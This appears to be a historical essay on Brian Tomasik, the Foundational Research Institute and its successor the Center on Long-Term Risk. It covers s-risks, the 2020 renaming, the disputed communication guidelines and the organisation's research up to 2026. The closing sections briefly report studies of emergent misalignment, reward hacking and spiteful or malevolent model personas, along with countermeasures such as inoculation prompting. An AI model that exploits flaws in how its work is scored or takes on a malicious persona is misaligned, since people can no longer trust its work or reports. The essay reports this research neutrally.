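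That November, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argued for working on AI, partly because of artificial sentience and s-risks. In June 2017, Max Daniel of FRI presented s-risks to a wider audience at Effective Altruism Global, a conference in Boston. He called them "the worst existential risks" in his title, placing them among the dangers to humanity's future that many in his audience already cared about.

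Sotala and Gloor (2017) presented the same concern in the journal *Informatica*, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They argued that people with many different value systems have reason to prevent s-risks, and that a superintelligent AI might prevent them as well as cause them. They cite Tomasik for the idea of suffering subroutines. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also cites a 2015 work by Tomasik as an example of early research in the field.

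Tomasik's connection to other papers is less certain. In August 2017 Caspar Oesterheld published a paper on cooperation between agents in different parts of a multiverse who cannot communicate. He argued that if two agents reason alike, one that chooses to cooperate has reason to expect the other to do the same. This would extend compromise to parties who could never sign or enforce an agreement. In his essay on astronomical suffering, Tomasik briefly makes a related point, that human decisions might correlate with those of aliens, but he revised the essay so often that he may have added this after talking to Oesterheld. He also credits Oesterheld there with a point about how competition from aliens could change an AI's goals, so ideas passed from colleagues to Tomasik as well.

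In February 2018 Tobias Baumann proposed "surrogate goals" to deflect threats. An AI would have an additional, harmless goal, so that anyone trying to extort something from it would threaten that goal instead of doing something terrible to sentient beings. Like Tomasik's preference for an AI that minimises something, this is a way to limit the damage when things go wrong. But Baumann was concerned with deliberate threats, while Tomasik was thinking of an AI that escapes control by accident. Since they had the same aim, they could easily have arrived at these ideas separately.

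## Tomasik's move to adviser and the renaming: dated titles and announcements

Sometime between August 2018 and June 2022, Tomasik went from researcher to adviser at the organisation. Neither he nor the organisation appears to have announced the change or given a reason for it, so the dates come from passing descriptions of his role, by him and others. The last dated use of "researcher" is in the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode of 16 August 2018 in which he and David Pearce debated whether moral value is objective.

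| Date | Role at FRI or CLR | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "working for" FRI | Tomasik |
| October 2016 | Research Lead | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2018 | co-founder and volunteer | Tomasik |
| August 2018 | researcher | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2022 | adviser | Tomasik |
| November 2026 | adviser | Center on Long-Term Risk |

The roles in the table may not have been successive. "Volunteer" describes pay and "Research Lead" describes duties, so Tomasik could have been both at once. The May 2018 date is when he last substantially revised his donation page. He first published the page in November 2014 and could have written "volunteer" at any time between those dates.

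His résumé is no clearer. At the top he writes that he "cofounded and advise[s]" the institute, but the job list still has him as "Researcher" from 2013 to the present. That entry covers FRI and his own website, so it may be accurate only for the website. In the same entry, beside figures from 2015, he writes that he helped "advise" FRI. Advising may therefore have been part of his work from early on, and he may have become an adviser by gradually losing his other duties, without a formal appointment.

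The top of the résumé gives the name CLR, so he must have edited it after March 2020. An online catalogue dates it to that year. If that is right, Tomasik (2020) was describing himself as an adviser in *Résumé* by the end of 2020, which would shorten the interval by a year and a half. But catalogues often list an old date for newer text, so the first secure date for this description is June 2022.

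Tomasik had probably stopped leading the research before the renaming. At the end of 2019, EAF wrote that its research team had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. This is not conclusive, because EAF was describing the qualifications it wanted and did not mention Tomasik. Timelines has no entry for a change in his role, but its chronology ends in February 2018 and also omits when he became Research Lead.

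### The 2022 note on donations

On 27 June 2022 Tomasik added a note to his donation page, where he had previously recommended FRI above all other charities. His top recommendation for reducing suffering in the long run was now the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), another group that does research and movement building on s-risks, "closely followed by" CLR. He advised both groups and thought both did important work, but he put CRS first because it needed money more.

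Tomasik planned to donate most of his own money over time to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare. He wrote that work on s-risks can feel very abstract, and that it is hard to know whether one's contribution does more good than harm. He wanted to put some of his resources into reducing suffering in the near term, to avoid feeling that he might be wasting his life on "excessive speculation".

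His favourite was the Humane Slaughter Association, which tries to make slaughter less painful. By 2022 he preferred welfare improvements to reducing meat consumption, reversing his 2009 ranking, because he had long been unsure whether eating less meat helps or harms wild animals. Less painful slaughter need not change how much land farming uses, so it largely avoids that uncertainty.

The note is evidence of how he divided his money, but not of why he became an adviser. He still ranked s-risk organisations highest by expected value, and he said he donated to animal charities partly because he could feel confident in them.

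### A new name and a narrower strategy

On 6 March 2020 FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF stopped using its own name except for its legal entities. In the announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) linked the new name to a new strategy of building a research community to reduce s-risks. The organisation had moved from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, where it hoped to attract staff more easily and work with researchers in London and Oxford. It had also appointed Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, as Research Director.

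Clifton was the main author of the new research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda says s-risks could arise through malice, accident or conflict, and it gives priority to conflict, especially threats by powerful AI systems against the things altruists care about. To win concessions, an AI might threaten to cause suffering because its opponent would hate that. The agenda therefore covers how AI systems could make believable promises, how they could bargain without destructive fights, and how their human overseers would behave. It also proposes experiments on whether present-day learning programs can learn to cooperate when each has a selfish incentive not to.

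The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work EAF's fund supported, described a "commitment race" in which each side has a reason to commit to a tough position before the other does, so both may bind themselves before they understand what they are ruling out. Tomasik's essay on compromise had treated the lack of enforceable promises as the main obstacle to a deal, but Kokotajlo argued that promises made too soon can also prevent one.

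The organisation thought the name "Foundational Research Institute" was "confusing and grandiose" for a small group, and others had told it so. British law also restricts the use of "institute". The word suggested that the group mainly produced academic publications, when it also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on their careers. In 2019, for example, it held three workshops, one with 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI, but by its own judgement it fell short of its goals for written research.

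EAF's name had also become misleading because the group had chosen it for its work coordinating effective altruists in German-speaking countries. It handed over that work in 2018. In Britain, people could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Staff and community members collected over 600 possible names, but the chosen name came from a brainstorming session among the core team. They decided to put "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement but not in the name. In their experience, academics and others outside effective altruism associated the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They thought "risk" would still suggest a focus on preventing bad outcomes.

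CLR's name does not include "suffering," but neither did FRI's. By contrast, Tomasik chose in 2008 to put "reducing suffering" in the name of his website because he wanted a phrase that general readers would find agreeable. CLR wanted a name that AI researchers would not mistake for a different line of work.

### The communication guidelines

In 2019, the year before the renaming, EAF and FRI wrote guidelines on how people concerned with s-risks should talk about the future. They worried that someone might conclude from such discussions that human extinction would be good and try to bring it about. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) identified a dangerous combination of three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value as one judges it, even against common-sense morality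 and nearly everyone's wishes, and that one should act on one's ideas literally and creatively.

EAF already argued against ignoring common-sense morality, and it did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. Its guidelines therefore asked authors to do less to promote the belief that the future will be bad, and preferably to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks. EAF asked those who did discuss whether the future would be bad overall to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting arguments against their own position. It also asked authors to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. EAF did not ask anyone to lie in these guidelines, and it gave honesty priority over cooperation where the two conflicted.

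EAF developed the guidelines with Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, who wrote a matching set for people focused on human survival. His *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to point out when an argument assumes that creating many happy future people is very valuable. Its endorsers included 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Nick Bostrom.

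Simon Knutsson (2019), a former FRI researcher who was then a doctoral student in philosophy, objected that the guidelines suppressed legitimate ideas. His paper *The World Destruction Argument* challenges moral views of the kind Beckstead had defended. After a journal had accepted the paper, Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused. He also objected that the guidelines suggested citing Beckstead's own dissertation, and that EAF had circulated them privately to people it did not employ. In July 2019 he asked FRI to remove him from its website.

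That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Knutsson asked whether the money had bought silence about pessimistic views. He had gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He added that he did not think anyone at EAF had malicious intentions.

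Other evidence partly supports his suspicion. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if people communicated about it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches that emphasised goals shared by different value systems. EAF expected the guidelines to make large funders more interested in s-risks and mentioned this grant as an example. The money and the guidelines were clearly connected, but none of this shows that the guidelines were a condition of the grant. Knutsson (2019) asked Torges about this that November and published an account of the exchange. Torges replied that he could not share more, and later said that EAF was not interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson it had nothing to add to its published description.

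A reader of EAF's plans for 2020 raised a different objection, that the exchange was lopsided. The reader argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about s-risks, so they give up little by mentioning them, while people with suffering-focused views had to present the case against their own ethics. EAF replied that the two documents contained similar requests, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most feedback had been positive. The reader accepted that the arrangement might be fair anyway.

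Under Beckstead's document, authors had to state their assumptions, whereas under EAF's they had to supply the opposing arguments or, preferably, avoid the subject. EAF could defend the difference by pointing out that only pessimists have an apparent reason to welcome extinction. That is a reason to write carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the pessimists are right, and readers unaware of the guidelines may mistake an author's silence for a lack of arguments. EAF later conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

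Tomasik's early essays only partly fit these guidelines. Vollmer and colleagues recommended his work on compromise as a model, and Beckstead cited him too. But Tomasik had also argued that space colonisation would probably increase suffering, and described in detail what that suffering might be like. The guidelines discouraged new public writing of that kind, though he had combined his pessimism with a case for cooperation.

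### Independence and the doubts of 2025

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) remained part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) until the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent British charity. After a funding shortfall, CLR cut its original 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and some staff volunteered for pay cuts. EAF entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024. Its president at the time was David Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on s-risks. In its closing notice, EAF asked its supporters to turn to CLR, which it described as continuing a similar mission.

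In January 2025 Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, stepped down because he no longer believed that anyone could tell whether attempts to reduce s-risks did more good than harm. Philosophers call this "cluelessness", which is a stronger claim than uncertainty. Someone who gives an action a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm is uncertain but can still expect it to help. Cluelessness means the evidence does not justify any such figures, or even a judgement about whether help or harm is more likely.

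The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. Clifton began spending part of his time on animal welfare grantmaking at Polaris Ventures, though he was not sure that animal welfare work avoided the problem. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and agreed that it is especially hard to act reliably against unlikely outcomes, but they thought the work should continue. Taylor left in August 2025, and Cook still runs the organisation. Clifton and Taylor are now trustees, according to CLR.

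Tomasik had worried since about 2010 that work on the far future might do net harm, and in 2022 he too had turned to animal welfare for his own giving. But he was willing to add up guesses, as in his example about nuclear war, and in 2022 he still thought s-risk work had the highest expected value. Clifton, by contrast, had come to doubt that such a sum was possible.

### Research in 2026

CLR's conceptual research now focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever the bargaining would otherwise have led to. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of resources. If they agree on an even split, each gets 50. If they fight, the damage leaves each with 20. Before they start, they could agree to replace any fight with a simulated contest, which does much less damage and leaves each with 45 on average. This changes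 nothing if they would have reached a deal, and gives each an average of 25 more units if they would have fought.

This works only if both sides keep bargaining as they would have before. An AI that knows a fight will do little damage may demand more, and two sides that would have settled for 50 each could end up with 45 each. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported studying when AI systems would fail to use such arrangements on their own, and when efforts to promote them might backfire.

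In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make these arrangements more likely, and in April it published a research agenda. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have begun testing whether AI models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, a danger close to the one Kokotajlo described in 2019. They are also building a test of how well models reason about the subject. CLR had very few people for this work, so it ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find researchers to hire. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads the agenda, was on the conceptual team that shared Clifton's doubts.

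The empirical researchers study "model personas", the characters that language models take on. Their work starts from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in unrelated situations. CLR staff worked on the paper that first reported the effect. They also showed that training on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, can cause it. In one case, the effect came from training on data that showed no bad behaviour.

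They also led work on a countermeasure, inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn to link the behaviour to the instruction, and is less likely to show it once the instruction is removed. Another project tests whether models trained on zero-sum games become spiteful in other settings. In 2026 the team decided to focus on malevolent personas. Six of that summer's eight research fellows worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on general strategy for reducing s-risks.

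The bargaining research continues a theme from Tomasik's essay on compromise, which he started the month FRI began. Safe Pareto improvements also develop Baumann's idea of surrogate goals, which CLR listed in its 2019 agenda as one way to bargain peacefully. CLR has now added to Tomasik's search for a good deal by also trying to limit the damage when there is no deal.

The work on personas departs further from the early essays. Gloor had argued that a terrible future would not require cruel people, and sadists played only a small part in Tomasik's comparison of two AI futures. CLR now gives most of its summer fellowships to a project about malice. It had listed malevolence as a neglected topic in 2019 and planned to make it a second focus in 2021, alongside bargaining.

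Much of Tomasik's writing is about whether simple programs can suffer, but neither main research programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) addresses that question. The possibility still matters to CLR's values. CLR says on its website that it wants to reduce the suffering of beings including "potential artificial minds of the future", and that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. But its stated goal is now to address "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, and people can share that goal without accepting CLR's view of happiness and suffering or having any opinion about which machines can feel.
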